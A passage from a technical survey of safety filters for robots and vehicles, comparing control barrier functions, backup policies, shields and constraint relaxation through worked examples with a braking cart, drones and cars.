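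This works only if the barriers do not oppose each other. The angle between any two of the vectors dᵢ, which describe how the input enters each constraint, must never exceed 90 degrees. The example meets this condition because its corner is at least a right angle. In one sharper corner, the same design lets the vehicle come within 0.48 metres, slightly less than it needs to stop. Breeden and Panagou fix this by adding a third barrier, an imaginary wall across the tip of the corner, which again makes the vehicle brake from 0.60 metres.

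They turn this repair into an algorithm that searches the states where the boundaries of two or more barriers meet, finds those with no permitted input, groups neighbouring ones and adds a barrier to exclude each group. It repeats this until no such state remains or the region is empty. They tried it on a rotating body with a sensitive instrument that must not point in either of two directions. It found two such groups and added a barrier for each, which took 1,052 seconds, or 0.30 seconds with sampling ten times coarser. Coarse sampling is sound only if the barriers have enough margin to cover the gaps between samples, so a designer can save computing time by giving up more of the region.

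### A constraint that keeps the program solvable

Xiao and colleagues leave the safety constraint as it is and add a second one, which they call a feasibility constraint. It is meant to keep the machine out of states where the next program would have no solution.

The cart from the earlier examples shows how this works. It can brake at up to 3 metres per second squared and should stay one second from an obstacle. With a gain of 3, the braking that the barrier condition requires is

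R = 4v − 3z

where v is the speed and z is the gap. The program has a solution as long as R is at most 3. If the cart brakes at exactly the required rate, R changes at the rate 3v − 4R. When R reaches 3, this rate is 3v − 12, which is zero or negative if v is at most 4. A speed limit of 4 metres per second therefore keeps the program solvable for good, provided that it is solvable at the start. The speed limit cannot conflict with the obstacle constraint, because braking helps to satisfy both.

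The cart in the earlier example was moving at 5 metres per second, and its program became infeasible after a third of a second. But the condition is stricter than necessary. With a gain of 2.5, the speed limit would be 4.2 metres per second, yet the program stayed solvable when the cart started 6 metres away at 5 metres per second.

In general, the added constraint must also have a permitted input at every state, so it may need another constraint to protect it, and so on. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by choosing the gains so that most of the new constraint coincides with the old one, leaving a simpler condition, which for the cart is the speed limit. If this condition meets certain requirements, the program stays solvable. They acknowledge that a suitable condition may not exist for every machine.

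The method was tested on a car with a desired speed of 24 metres per second, following another at 13.9, with braking limited to 0.4 g. If both gains are 1, the formula gives a speed limit of about 21.7, so the car can never reach its desired speed. Gains of 0.5 and 1 raise the limit to about 25.7, and in simulation the car reached 24 while the program stayed feasible throughout. An older remedy, which adds a minimum braking distance to the safety rule, still led to an infeasible program because the new rule conflicted with the brake limit.

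When a machine responds to commands after a delay, a similar analysis is needed for the state it will be in when the command takes effect. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* has the controller predict that state, and gives an exact condition for one state limit and one input limit to be compatible there. If each limit can be met alone, the two conflict only where they push the controller's correction in exactly opposite directions and their combined requirements are too strict. Allowing for prediction errors makes both requirements stricter, so a more cautious controller is harder to keep feasible.

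### Shields that always have an action

A shield built from a finite game always has an action it can permit inside its winning region. But robots move through continuous space, and rules written for them directly in real numbers do not automatically guarantee such an action. Kim and colleagues call a shield proper if, for every observation and every history it may have stored, it can return an action that satisfies the rules.

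The property to check is realizability, which means that whatever the environment does, some action satisfies the rules. This is stronger than satisfiability, which requires only that some combination of events and actions satisfies them. For example, the rule "stay 2 metres from every obstacle" is satisfiable, but it is not realizable if an obstacle can appear 1 metre away.

Kim and colleagues write their rules in a temporal logic that can refer to real-valued quantities such as distances. For rules that compare present values with past ones, no algorithm is certain to finish checking realizability. They therefore restrict the rules to cases where the relevant next values follow from the current state and action, and prove that a program can then always decide realizability. The check runs before deployment. If it fails, the designer has to change the rules or the machine.

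They tested this on a simulated robot that uses a laser scanner to navigate around unknown obstacles. One set of rules prevents collisions. Another stops the robot from going in circles by forbidding it to repeat a recent action at the same place and heading. The shield stores a fixed number of recent steps and sorts actions into a fixed number of kinds. With 100 stored steps and 3 kinds of action, the shield ran out of permitted actions in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 kinds it never ran out, but the check proved that this version was also unrealizable, because a robot that kept returning to the same spot could in principle use up all 30 kinds while they were still in the shield's memory.

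This is a strong reason to prove compatibility instead of testing for it. By the rule of three, no failures in 500 episodes is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6 percent. At that rate, a robot making 100 trips a day would have no permitted action about every other day.

The proved shield reduced collisions without making the robot less useful. Without a shield, four trained policies collided in 1 to 4 percent of runs. With both sets of rules, they never collided and succeeded slightly more often. A fifth policy, which received no scanner data, collided in 78 percent of runs and succeeded in 22 percent without a shield. With both sets of rules and an optimizer that chose the safe turn closest to the policy's own, it collided in 1 percent and succeeded in 69 percent. The remaining collisions involved obstacles that the scanner's beams had missed. A realizability proof cannot prevent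 such collisions.

### Measuring the margin while the machine runs

Some designers cannot check the whole region in advance, but they can make the controller steer away from conflicts as it goes. *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, by Yang and He, develops this approach for drones. The joint-feasibility margin is the same quantity that Tan and Dimarogonas compute at the centre of each cube. With each constraint written as cᵢ + dᵢ·u ≥ 0, it is

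M = max over u in U of minᵢ (cᵢ + dᵢ·u)

For each admissible input, the inner minimum is the value of the worst constraint. The outer maximum finds the input that makes this value as large as possible. The program has a solution exactly when M is zero or positive. The vectors dᵢ have length 1 in this study, so M is an acceleration.

The margin has an equivalent form, called the dual:

M = min over μ of [ max over u in U of (Σ μᵢdᵢ)·u + Σ μᵢcᵢ ]

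The weights μᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. For a given weighting, the first term is the most that the actuators can contribute to the combined constraints within their input limits, and the second is what the current state contributes. If some weighting makes the total negative, no input can satisfy all the constraints, and the weights that minimize the total show which constraints cause the conflict.

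Yang and He first consider a single control step. A drone must stay within 500 metres of two fixed stations that are 200 metres apart. It is 450 metres from both and flying away from them at 20.45 metres per second, and its task controller commands it to speed up at 2 metres per second squared, the limit along each axis. The margin is 12.03, so the CBF-QP passes the command unchanged, but half a second later the margin would be −0.19.

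Each constraint alone would still have a solution at that point, with a margin of 0.15 to 0.34, so a controller that checked them separately would not detect the conflict. To satisfy both, the drone would have to accelerate toward each station at about 2.14 metres per second squared, but full braking straight back gives it only 1.95 toward each. Accelerating sideways as well could raise this to 2.39 toward one station, but would take the drone away from the other. The dual weights are almost exactly one half each, so the two constraints contribute about equally to the conflict.

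The margin controller predicts the margin one step ahead for nine commands, evenly spaced between the CBF-QP's output and the input with the largest current margin. It picks the command closest to the CBF-QP's output among those whose predicted margin reaches a chosen target, or the one with the largest predicted margin if none does. The chosen command then goes through the same CBF-QP as before, with all constraints still hard. In the example, with a target of 1, the controller reduced the acceleration from 2 to about 0.5, which left a margin of 1.46 at the next step. At a lower speed of 18 metres per second, it did not change the command.

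In the second experiment, four drones form a radio chain from two fixed stations to a vessel. Linked drones must stay within 850 metres of each other, all drones must keep at least 10 metres apart, and the last one must remain within 50 metres of the vessel for 30 seconds. At each of two vessel distances, Yang and He ran both controllers from the same 20 slightly different starting states. At the greater distance, which they call critical, the chain can reach the vessel only if its longest link stretches to 840 metres.

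| | Vessel at 1,097 m | Vessel at 1,219 m (critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed by the plain CBF-QP | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Runs completed by the margin controller | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Completion time of the margin controller | 74.0–74.5 s | 76.5 s |
| Commands changed by the margin controller per run | 0 | 30–35 |

At the critical distance, the plain CBF-QP became infeasible after 32 or 32.5 seconds in every run. The link that contributed most to the conflict was then 825 to 832 metres long, so the program failed before the drones exceeded the radio limit. The margin controller first intervened one to two seconds before that point, while its margin was still between 14 and 21. It kept the program solvable until the task was complete, and it did not intervene in the easier task.

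However, the forecast covers only one step, and a positive margin at the next step does not guarantee that any command will keep it positive after that. For example, the cart moving at 9 metres per second, 12 metres from an obstacle, can no longer avoid a collision. But if it brakes fully for a tenth of a second, the barrier condition then requires braking of only about 1.5, half of what the brakes can deliver, so a one-step forecast would still show a comfortable margin.

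The method also doesn't ensure that any of the nine commands reaches the target margin. In half of the critical runs, none did when the controller first intervened, so it used the command with the largest margin. If the current margin is negative, the algorithm reports a failure. The forecast assumes that the other drones will follow their own CBF-QP outputs, although the margin controller may change those too. The simulations had no wind or other disturbances, and they used one target margin for the chain of drones and one critical distance. They show that acting early can prevent a conflict, but they don't establish recursive feasibility.

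### What the proofs cost

Critics object that these guarantees either shrink the region where a machine may operate or cover only special kinds of machine. Much of the evidence comes from the proponents. Breeden and Panagou say their regions are generally smaller than those from methods that compute the largest possible safe region. Kim and colleagues note that their check covers every state, including those a shielded robot could never reach, so it may reject rules that would work in practice.

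Proponents can reply that some of the lost region was never safe. In the corner example, the separate barriers let the vehicle come within 0.29 metres, but it needs 0.50 metres to stop. The compatible design requires 0.60 metres, which is 0.31 more than the separate barriers. Of that 0.31, 0.21 covered states from which a crash was certain, and only 0.10 covered safe states given up to obtain the proof. Retuning can also recover some of the lost performance, as it did for the car that could not reach its desired speed. The loss from requiring a proof therefore varies between designs, and a smaller region alone does not show that the method is too cautious.

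The complaint about special machines is harder to answer. Exact results exist for linear systems and for machines that can steer each output independently. For other systems, designers rely on simplified models, which depend on a tracking controller, or on searches that slow down as state variables are added. Proponents can reply that engineers should choose machines and rules they can verify, as they do in other safety-critical fields. This is reasonable for an aircraft's flight limits, but less so for a delivery robot on a crowded pavement, where nobody can list all the constraints in advance.

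The proofs also cover only the constraints that the designer included. Suppose the designer of the cart knows about the standing passenger and the braking limit of 1.5 metres per second squared. The same calculation then gives a speed limit of 2 metres per second instead of 4, and no conflict arises. But if the braking limit takes effect only when the cart is already moving at 5 metres per second and is 6 metres from an obstacle, the cart cannot stop in time without exceeding the limit, and no earlier proof helps. Xiao and colleagues assume that the safety constraints do not conflict, and suggest relaxing some of them by priority if they do. So even a method built to keep the program solvable needs a decision about which rule to relax when the rules are incompatible.

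## View two: a checked fallback should always be available

Proponents of the second view want the controller to have a verified fallback at every moment and to permit any command that keeps it available. They think safety does not require ruling out every conflict in advance, which would mean knowing all the constraints and proving them compatible wherever the machine may go. Similarly, careful drivers cannot foresee every hazard, but they don't need to if they can always stop within the distance they can see.

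A fallback policy counts as a backup policy only if it provably brings the machine to a set of states where it can stay safe indefinitely. For example, braking hard is a backup policy for a vehicle only where it provably ends in a safe stop.

### How a backup policy keeps the program solvable

Backup control barrier functions (backup CBFs) build this idea into the CBF-QP. The designer first chooses a backup set, a small region of acceptable states where a simple controller can hold the machine forever. For the cart, this could be standing still short of the obstacle. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* that such a region is usually much easier to find than a proof that the machine can stay in the whole safe set. Next, the designer writes a backup policy that respects the input limits and keeps the machine in the backup set once it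 is there. The cart's policy is to brake fully and then stay stopped.

At every time step, the controller simulates what would happen if the backup policy took over now and ran for T seconds. Let φ(τ, x) be the predicted state after τ seconds, starting from state x. The controller counts x as safe if

h(φ(τ, x)) ≥ 0 for every τ from 0 to T, and h_b(φ(T, x)) ≥ 0

Here h is non-negative in acceptable states and h_b is non-negative in the backup set, so the simulated machine must avoid failure throughout and end up in the backup set. The states that pass this test form the implicit safe set. It is called implicit because the controller tests only the current state, so nobody has to compute the set's boundary.

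For the cart, h can simply be the gap to the obstacle. With a gap z, a speed v and full braking at 3 metres per second squared, the smallest gap in the simulation is

H = z − v²/6

At 5 metres per second and 6 metres, H is 1.83 metres, so the state is safe. At 9 metres per second and 12 metres, H is −1.5 metres, so the state is unsafe, although the one-second rule counted it as safe.

The filter then imposes barrier conditions along the simulated trajectory. The input it applies now must not make the margin at any predicted state shrink too fast:

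ḣ(φ(τ, x), u) ≥ −γh(φ(τ, x))

A similar condition applies to h_b at the end of the simulation. The rest of the program is the same as in an ordinary CBF-QP.

The backup policy provides such an input. If the machine follows the policy for a moment, it moves along the trajectory that the controller has just simulated. The next simulation repeats the rest of that trajectory and continues inside the backup set, so the machine is still in the implicit safe set. With suitable gains, the backup input therefore meets every condition, and the program has a solution at every state in the implicit safe set, even if h is not a valid CBF. The controller rarely has to apply the backup input, because it can use any input that meets the conditions.

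If the cart's filter tracks only the smallest gap H, the rate of change of H is −v(1 + u/3). This rate is zero under full braking, so full braking meets the barrier condition whatever the gain. With a gain of 1, a cart 6 metres away and travelling at 5 metres per second must brake at 1.9 metres per second squared or more, whereas the one-second rule requires at least 4.

The proof shows that suitable gains exist, but not every gain works. A filter that checks each point of the simulation separately also checks the present moment, where the cart's condition is v ≤ γz and does not depend on the input. With a gain of 1, a cart moving at 1 metre per second fails this condition 0.2 metres from the obstacle, although it needs only 0.17 metres to stop. Replacing γh with a large enough multiple of the square root of h solves the problem for the cart.

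### Blending the two commands

Backup CBFs require a lot of computation at each step, so van Wijk and colleagues developed a cheaper version. It mixes the nominal and backup commands:

u = (1 − μ)u_nom + μu_backup

The controller chooses the smallest weight μ between 0 and 1 that meets all the barrier conditions. Because μ is a single number, each condition becomes a + bμ ≥ 0, where a is the margin by which the nominal command satisfies the condition (negative if it violates it) and b is the change in that margin from switching entirely to the backup command. The chosen μ is the largest value of −a/b among the conditions with positive b, or zero if the nominal command already meets them all. A solution always exists for suitable gains, since μ = 1 gives the backup command. If both commands respect the input limits, the mixture normally does too.

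Suppose the nominal command is to accelerate the cart at 1 metre per second squared, but the condition requires braking at 1.9. Then a is −4.83, b is 6.67 and μ is 0.725, so the mixture is exactly −1.9.

An older method also blends the two commands but sets μ by a fixed formula that depends only on the distance to the edge of the implicit safe set. It is also safe but can oscillate when the commands pull in opposite directions. Van Wijk and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated aircraft flying at 200 metres per second toward a boundary it was not allowed to cross. The backup policy was a steady turn with a 45-degree bank, which at this speed has a radius of about 4.1 kilometres, and the backup set consisted of circles that stay clear of the boundary. All the methods kept the aircraft from crossing, but the older blend made it roll back and forth near the boundary. With the new blend,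 the aircraft flew smoothly, and each step required integrating 24 differential equations, compared with 72 for the full backup CBF.

Blending limits the controller to mixtures of two commands. If the backup manoeuvre changes both roll and lift, the blend changes both in the same proportion, even when changing one would be enough. The full quadratic program can search all admissible inputs.

### Several fallbacks at once

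A single backup policy can stop working when conditions change. For example, braking does not help a robot in a corridor if an oncoming stretcher fills the whole width. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the controller a library of fallback policies, such as stopping, reversing and turning in various directions, and simulates them all in parallel at each step.

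The controller discards every policy whose simulated trajectory breaks a constraint. For each remaining policy, it finds the inputs that meet the corresponding barrier condition, then selects the policy with the largest set. A single quadratic program finds the input in that set closest to the nominal command. The selected policy therefore determines which inputs are allowed but does not normally drive the machine. If no policy qualifies, the controller directly applies the one with the largest predicted margin, without any guarantee.

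These policies need not be backup policies. A simulation that shows no collision for three seconds does not rule out a collision in the fourth, so in general the library does not ensure recursive feasibility. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues prove that the library does ensure it if all the policies are backup policies with valid barrier functions and neither the machine nor its constraints change. Under those conditions, the policy selected at one step still qualifies at the next.

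They also give a condition under which the library must contain a policy that is safe for the length of the simulation. Suppose some policy would take the robot along a path that stays at least 1 metre from every obstacle. A library policy that keeps the robot less than 1 metre from that path throughout also avoids the obstacles. Libraries that cover the possible movements more finely can therefore contain safe policies for tighter gaps.

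In simulations, they compared the library with other filters in four settings, each with 100 trials:

- **Hospital corridor:** Stretchers moving at 3 metres per second filled the corridor. The robot's top speed was 2.85, so it could escape only by entering a room.
- **Icy road:** A car at 10 metres per second met one or two obstacles on black ice, where friction was a quarter of its normal value.
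- **Warehouse:** A drone flew between waypoints among 45 moving obstacles, which it detected only at short range.
- **Open space:** A drone with a more realistic flight model crossed a space with 48 moving obstacles.

The table shows how often each filter ended in a collision or an infeasible program.

| Filter | Hospital corridor | Icy road | Warehouse | Open space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF with one policy | 98% | 34–62% | 74% | 15% |
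| One fallback policy, no backup set | 100% | 14–78% | 75% | 1% |
| Several backup CBFs, smallest change to the command | 100% | 0% | 85% | 84% |
| Policy library, smallest change to the command | 96% | 34% | 82% | 16% |
| Policy library, largest set of inputs | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ranges for the icy road come from different choices of the single policy. In the corridor, the library also timed out in 2 percent of trials. In the warehouse, the library's failure rate fell from 8 percent with four escape directions to zero with 64.

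How a filter chose among the policies mattered as much as having several. In the corridor, the filters that chose the smallest immediate change were also able to send the robot into a room, but they tended to keep it on its route until it was too late.

These results show how the filters perform when a proof's premises fail, which is the case the library was designed for. The backup policies were valid for the initial conditions, but the experiments then introduced ice or new obstacles that could invalidate them, so the results don't test backup CBFs under the conditions their proofs require. In the open-space setting, a single unproved fallback did almost as well as the library. By the rule of three, no failures in 100 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 percent.

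### Keeping the last good plan

A predictive safety filter computes a new fallback plan at every step. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger developed the method for learned controllers. The filter looks for a sequence of inputs whose first element is as close as possible to the nominal command. The predicted states must satisfy all the constraints, and the last one must lie in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the machine safe. The filter applies the first input and stores the rest of the plan.

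Suppose the cart is again moving at 5 metres per second, 6 metres from the obstacle, and the filter plans in half-second steps. If the nominal command is to accelerate, the closest first input to that command that still lets the cart stop in time is to brake at 0.75 metres per second squared. The rest of the plan is to brake at 3 for three steps and at 0.25 for one, which stops the cart exactly at the obstacle.

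At the next step, the stored inputs plus one input from the terminal controller still form a valid plan, so the problem remains solvable if the model is exact. If the solver fails anyway, perhaps because it runs out of time, the cart can apply the next stored input and brake at 3. The plan in this example leaves no spare distance, so a real filter would need a margin for errors.

The terminal set does the same job as the backup set. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues note that engineers often leave it out when it is hard to construct, and that the resulting controllers still work very well in practice. But without it, a plan may end in a state from which the system cannot continue safely.

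A stored plan also loses its guarantee if a disturbance pushes the machine into a state where no valid plan exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive control barrier functions handle this case. The controller first adds slack variables to the constraints on the predicted states and finds the plan with the smallest total violation. This total is zero where a valid plan exists and positive elsewhere. The controller then finds the input closest to the nominal command while allowing no more violation than that plan has. Under suitable conditions on the terminal set and its surroundings, the total decreases over time, so the machine returns to the region where valid plans exist.

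This guarantees recovery but does not prevent the violation itself. It is useful for a motor that has briefly exceeded its temperature limit, but it cannot undo a collision.

### Shields when every action is too risky

In a dangerous state, where every action exceeds the shield's threshold, Rieder and colleagues' rule permits only the safest action, so the decision-maker has no choice even when another action carries almost the same risk. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore permits every action whose risk is within a chosen distance κ of the lowest. For example, if the risk is 20 percent for braking, 23 percent for swerving and 60 percent for holding speed, a κ of 5 percentage points permits braking and swerving.

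*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar rule in practice. However, its theory assumes that an action below the threshold is always available, which is false in exactly the states where the rule is needed.

Jansen and colleagues avoid the empty list in another way. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), they compare each action with the safest one available instead of using a fixed limit. Their shield permits an action if

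ρ · risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk of any action in s

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user sets. The safest action always passes. If ρ is 1, only the safest actions pass, and if it is one half, an action may carry up to twice the lowest risk. The table compares this rule with a fixed limit of 10 percent.

| Risk of braking | Risk of swerving | Risk of holding speed | Permitted by the fixed limit | Permitted by the relative rule, ρ = ½ |
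|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 8% | All three | Brake, swerve |
| 30% | 50% | 90% | None | Brake, swerve |

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends relative thresholds because they adapt to the situation and always leave the decision-maker an action. But a relative threshold is stricter than the fixed limit when risks are low and more lenient when they are high. In the second row, it permits a swerve with a 50 percent risk even though braking has a risk of only 30 percent. A designer could combine the two by using a fixed limit in ordinary states and the safest-action rule in dangerous ones.

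Like the fixed threshold, these rules do not limit the total risk over a journey. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee such a limit and be maximally permissive, meaning it never blocks a decision-maker that already respects the limit. Designers who want a firm limit must therefore accept some unnecessary interventions.

### Handing control back

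A fallback must also end, or the machine never resumes its task. After a shield corrects a wrong command, the next commands may no longer fit the state that the correction produced.

*Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with traffic lights where two roads cross. The two lights must never be green together, and both must be red before green moves from one road to the other. Suppose the controller wrongly turns both green and then, at the next step, gives green to the first road only. If the shield corrects the error by giving green to the second road only, it must override the next command too, because both lights have to turn red first. If it instead turns both lights red, it can accept the next command. The shield has to correct the error before it receives the next command, so it should choose the correction that lets it hand back control soonest,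 whatever the controller does next.

A k-stabilizing shield is guaranteed to deviate from the controller's commands for at most k consecutive steps after each wrong command. For some systems, no k is large enough. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a drone that must leave a restricted zone within two steps. An operator orders it to stay there, and the shield sends it to a waypoint outside. The operator's planning software continues as if the drone were still in the zone and orders it to a waypoint it can no longer reach directly. The shield has to send the drone on a detour, the operator changes the destination, and the drone again cannot follow the order directly. This could go on forever, so no k-stabilizing shield exists.

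An admissible shield still works in this case. When it can guarantee a return within some number of steps, it does so in the fewest possible, like a k-stabilizing shield. Otherwise, it chooses the correction that allows the quickest return if the controller cooperates. For example, the drone catches up when the operator tells it to wait at a waypoint. Both kinds of shield always enforce the safety rules and differ only in what they do when they cannot guarantee a return.

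Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues tested both kinds on a bus arbiter, the circuit that controls which part of a chip may use a shared connection. They tried nine sets of rules and a fail-safe mode. In that mode, if a second error occurs during recovery, the shield stops trying to return control and only enforces the rules.

| | Six sets of rules | Three sets of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Does a k-stabilizing shield exist? | Yes | No, so they used an admissible shield |
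| Steps until control returns | 2–5, guaranteed | 2–5, if the arbiter cooperates |
| Steps with the fail-safe mode | 1–2, guaranteed | 1–2, if the arbiter cooperates |
| Time to compute the shield | 0.1–325 s | 66–786 s |
| Time with the fail-safe mode | 0.1–242 s | 45–432 s |

They concluded that the time saved by the fail-safe mode did not justify losing the ability to recover from repeated errors.

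A shield can spoil the task even if it returns control promptly. In another example from Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, an arbiter keeps granting two resources at once, which the rules forbid. Each time, the shield corrects this by granting only the second, so nobody ever gets the first. They extend their method so that the shield preserves such guarantees of progress if the original system meets them.

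### Conservatism, model errors and computing time

Critics object that a filter built on a fallback rules out states that are safe for other reasons. If the cart's only backup policy is to brake gently at 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 8.3 metres to stop from 5 metres per second, so the filter treats a gap of 6 metres as unsafe, even though full braking would stop the cart in 4.2 metres. A short simulation can also make the filter too strict. If it covers only one second, the cart must be able to stop within that second, which limits it to 3 metres per second with full braking, even on an empty floor.

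Kim, Okamoto and colleagues observe that filters that rely on a backup manoeuvre can override a safe nominal command merely because the manoeuvre is a poor fit for the situation. They add the nominal policy to the policy library, so that the controller also simulates what would happen without intervention. But this weakens the guarantee, because the nominal policy is usually not a backup policy.

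A fixed fallback can also interfere with the task, since filters that switch at the last moment tend to cause jerky motion and can get stuck. In a car, the driver feels the sudden switch. To avoid these problems, the shield that Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) describe in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* checks the policy several steps ahead. If it finds a problem, it simulates different routes with safety corrections and uses the results to choose among the safe actions. In grid worlds, even short simulations could be enough to find the best path. The shield still relies on a proven safety controller, which Jin et al. assume is available.

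The objection about models is more serious, because the proof concerns a simulated trajectory. If the cart's brakes are 10 percent weaker than the model assumes, it needs 4.63 metres to stop from 5 metres per second instead of 4.17. A filter that lets the cart use the whole implicit safe set could then cause a collision. A wrong model can also make the fallback unsuitable, for example if the designer assumed that stopping was always safe and the car stops on a public road.

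Several methods add a safety margin to the simulated trajectory. In Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, the controller estimates unknown quantities such as mass or damping and tightens the constraints according to how wrong the estimates could be. The bound on the trajectory error can grow exponentially with the length of the simulation. A longer simulation lets the machine move further from its backup set, but it may need a margin so large that little of this extra range remains.

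For outside disturbances such as wind, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, reduce the margin as the controller learns more. If a disturbance never exceeds D and never changes faster than R, the error in one of their estimators after t seconds is at most

D·e^(−λt) + (R/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

where λ is the speed of the estimator. With D = 1, R = 0.2 and λ = 2, this bound falls from 1 to about 0.22 after one second and eventually to 0.1. So the controller has to be cautious mainly at the start.

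The controller may also be wrong about the machine's current position or speed. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) surround the trajectory simulated from the estimated state with an envelope that contains the true trajectory. If the envelope is safe, so is the machine, and they prove that a permitted input still exists. All these proofs assume known error bounds and a backup policy that works for every error within them, and an unexpected patch of ice can break both assumptions.

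The amount of computation depends on the method. At each step, a backup CBF for a machine with n state variables integrates n + n² differential equations, while the blend integrates 3n. For a drone with 12 state variables, the backup CBF integrates 156 equations and the blend 36. On the icy road, the filter that solved a separate backup program for each policy took 494 milliseconds per step on a laptop, which is far too slow for a car that needs a new command many times a second. The policy library took 6 milliseconds, because its simulations are simpler and it solves only one quadratic program. Shields do their heavy computation before the machine goes into use, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states in the specification. For a map with 15 waypoints, it took Humphrey and colleagues between 12 and 690 seconds, depending on which rules they included.

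## View three: constraints should be relaxed by the smallest amount

A controller may also have no fallback that satisfies every constraint. When the cart's passenger is standing and the obstacle is close, every available policy breaks one of the two rules, but the motor still receives some input at the next time step. On the third view, the controller should choose the violation deliberately and keep it as small as possible.

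Without a rule for relaxing constraints, the outcome depends on how the software happens to be written. When the solver returns no solution, the software might repeat the last input, cut the power or let the nominal command through. Chen, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments*, tested the last of these on a simulated humanoid robot. The safety program failed to find a solution in crowded spaces, where the robot most needed the filter. Whenever this happened, the unfiltered command went to the joints, and the robot moved its arms into obstacles.

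### Slack variables and penalties

To relax a constraint, the designer adds a slack variable that is zero or positive:

cᵢ + dᵢ·u + sᵢ ≥ 0

The optimizer then minimizes a penalty such as Σ wᵢsᵢ², where the weight wᵢ sets how much a violation of rule i counts. The limits of motors and brakes get no slack, because the hardware cannot exceed them.

For the cart with a gain of 3, the obstacle rule requires braking of at least 2 metres per second squared, and the passenger rule allows at most 1.5. If the cart brakes at some rate b between the two, it violates the obstacle rule by 2 − b and the passenger rule by b − 1.5. Ignoring the nominal command for now, the smallest weighted sum of squares is at

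b = (2w₁ + 1.5w₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

where w₁ is the weight of the obstacle rule and w₂ that of the passenger rule.

| Weights, obstacle to passenger | Braking | Violation of the obstacle rule | Violation of the passenger rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 to 1 | 1.95 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Strict priority for the obstacle | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The shape of the penalty affects the result as much as the weights do. When two rules conflict, a squared penalty spreads the violation over both, because two small violations give a smaller total penalty than one large one. If the penalty is instead proportional to the violation, the optimizer violates only the rule with the lower weight, so the result is the same as strict priority even when the weights are 1.1 and 1.

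The nominal command also affects how far each constraint is relaxed. Suppose the command is to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, and the optimizer minimizes the squared distance from this command plus w times the sum of the two squared violations. With w = 1, the cart brakes at only 0.5 metres per second squared. With w = 10 it brakes at 1.62, and with w = 100 at 1.74. A low weight therefore makes the cart violate the obstacle rule more in order to stay closer to the command.

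This can happen even when the rules do not conflict. If the passenger sits down and the braking limit no longer applies, braking at 2 breaks no rule, but with w = 10 the cart brakes at only 1.73. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, point out this side effect of slack variables and avoid it by solving three programs. The first finds the smallest possible violation of the safety constraint. The second holds that violation fixed and finds the smallest shortfall on the goal. The third holds both fixed and finds the input closest to the nominal command. They prove that the result is the limit of a single program with weights of 1 for the command, q for the goal and q² for safety, as q grows without bound, so solving that program with a large q gives nearly the same answer in one step.

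### Relaxing the gain

Some methods leave the boundary of the safe set alone and relax only how fast the machine may approach it. In the optimal-decay method of Zeng and colleagues, the optimizer chooses a multiplier ω for the gain along with the input:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −ωγh(x)

The controller penalises moving ω away from a preferred value ω₀, usually 1, by p(ω − ω₀)². With a gain of 1 and no passenger, a cart travelling at 5 metres per second and 6 metres from the obstacle would have to brake at 4 metres per second squared, which its brakes cannot do. Raising ω to 2 lowers the required braking to 3, so the cart brakes fully and stops safely.

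At the boundary ω has no effect, so the method never relaxes the condition that keeps the machine in the set. But if the penalty for changing ω is too small, the cart can reach the boundary in a state from which it cannot stay in the set. Suppose the penalty is close to zero and the nominal command is to hold speed. The optimizer raises ω instead of braking, and the cart reaches the boundary after 0.2 seconds. The barrier condition then requires braking of 5, whatever the value of ω. In the simulations by Zeng and colleagues, the car left its safe set with a penalty of 100 but stayed inside with a penalty of 10⁸.

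*On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) shows when the method does guarantee safety. With ω constrained to be zero or positive, the program has a solution everywhere in the safe set, including its boundary, as long as h is already rising at every boundary state where the input cannot affect it. Under mild smoothness assumptions, the machine then stays in the set. This condition on h is easier to check than the ordinary CBF condition, because the designer only has to examine the boundary and does not have to find a suitable gain.

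One of their examples is a machine that must keep its position between −1 and 1. The standard construction gives a barrier function that the input cannot affect when the machine is in the middle. With the gains they used, the ordinary condition fails there at any speed above about 1.41, even though the middle is the point farthest from the limits. Their plots show the ordinary controller's output growing without bound near this point. At a speed of 1.5, raising the gain by an eighth satisfies the condition, and the optimal-decay controller behaves smoothly.

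However, these proofs allow inputs of any size, and the cart's problem is its limited brakes. Zeng and colleagues include input limits, but they allow the multiplier ω to be negative, which is dangerous once the machine is outside the safe set. A cart moving at 5 metres per second, 4.5 metres from the obstacle, has already broken the one-second rule, with h = −0.5, but can still stop in 4.2 metres. With a gain of 1 and ω = −10, the barrier condition lets it hold its speed and crash. Xie and colleagues found the same fault in a car-following simulation that started with too small a gap and a desired speed above that of the car in front. The ordinary program soon became infeasible, the optimal-decay controller caused a collision, and their safety-first controller recovered. However, their penalty on changing ω was only 0.2, and a much heavier one would have kept ω as close to 1 as the brakes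 allowed.

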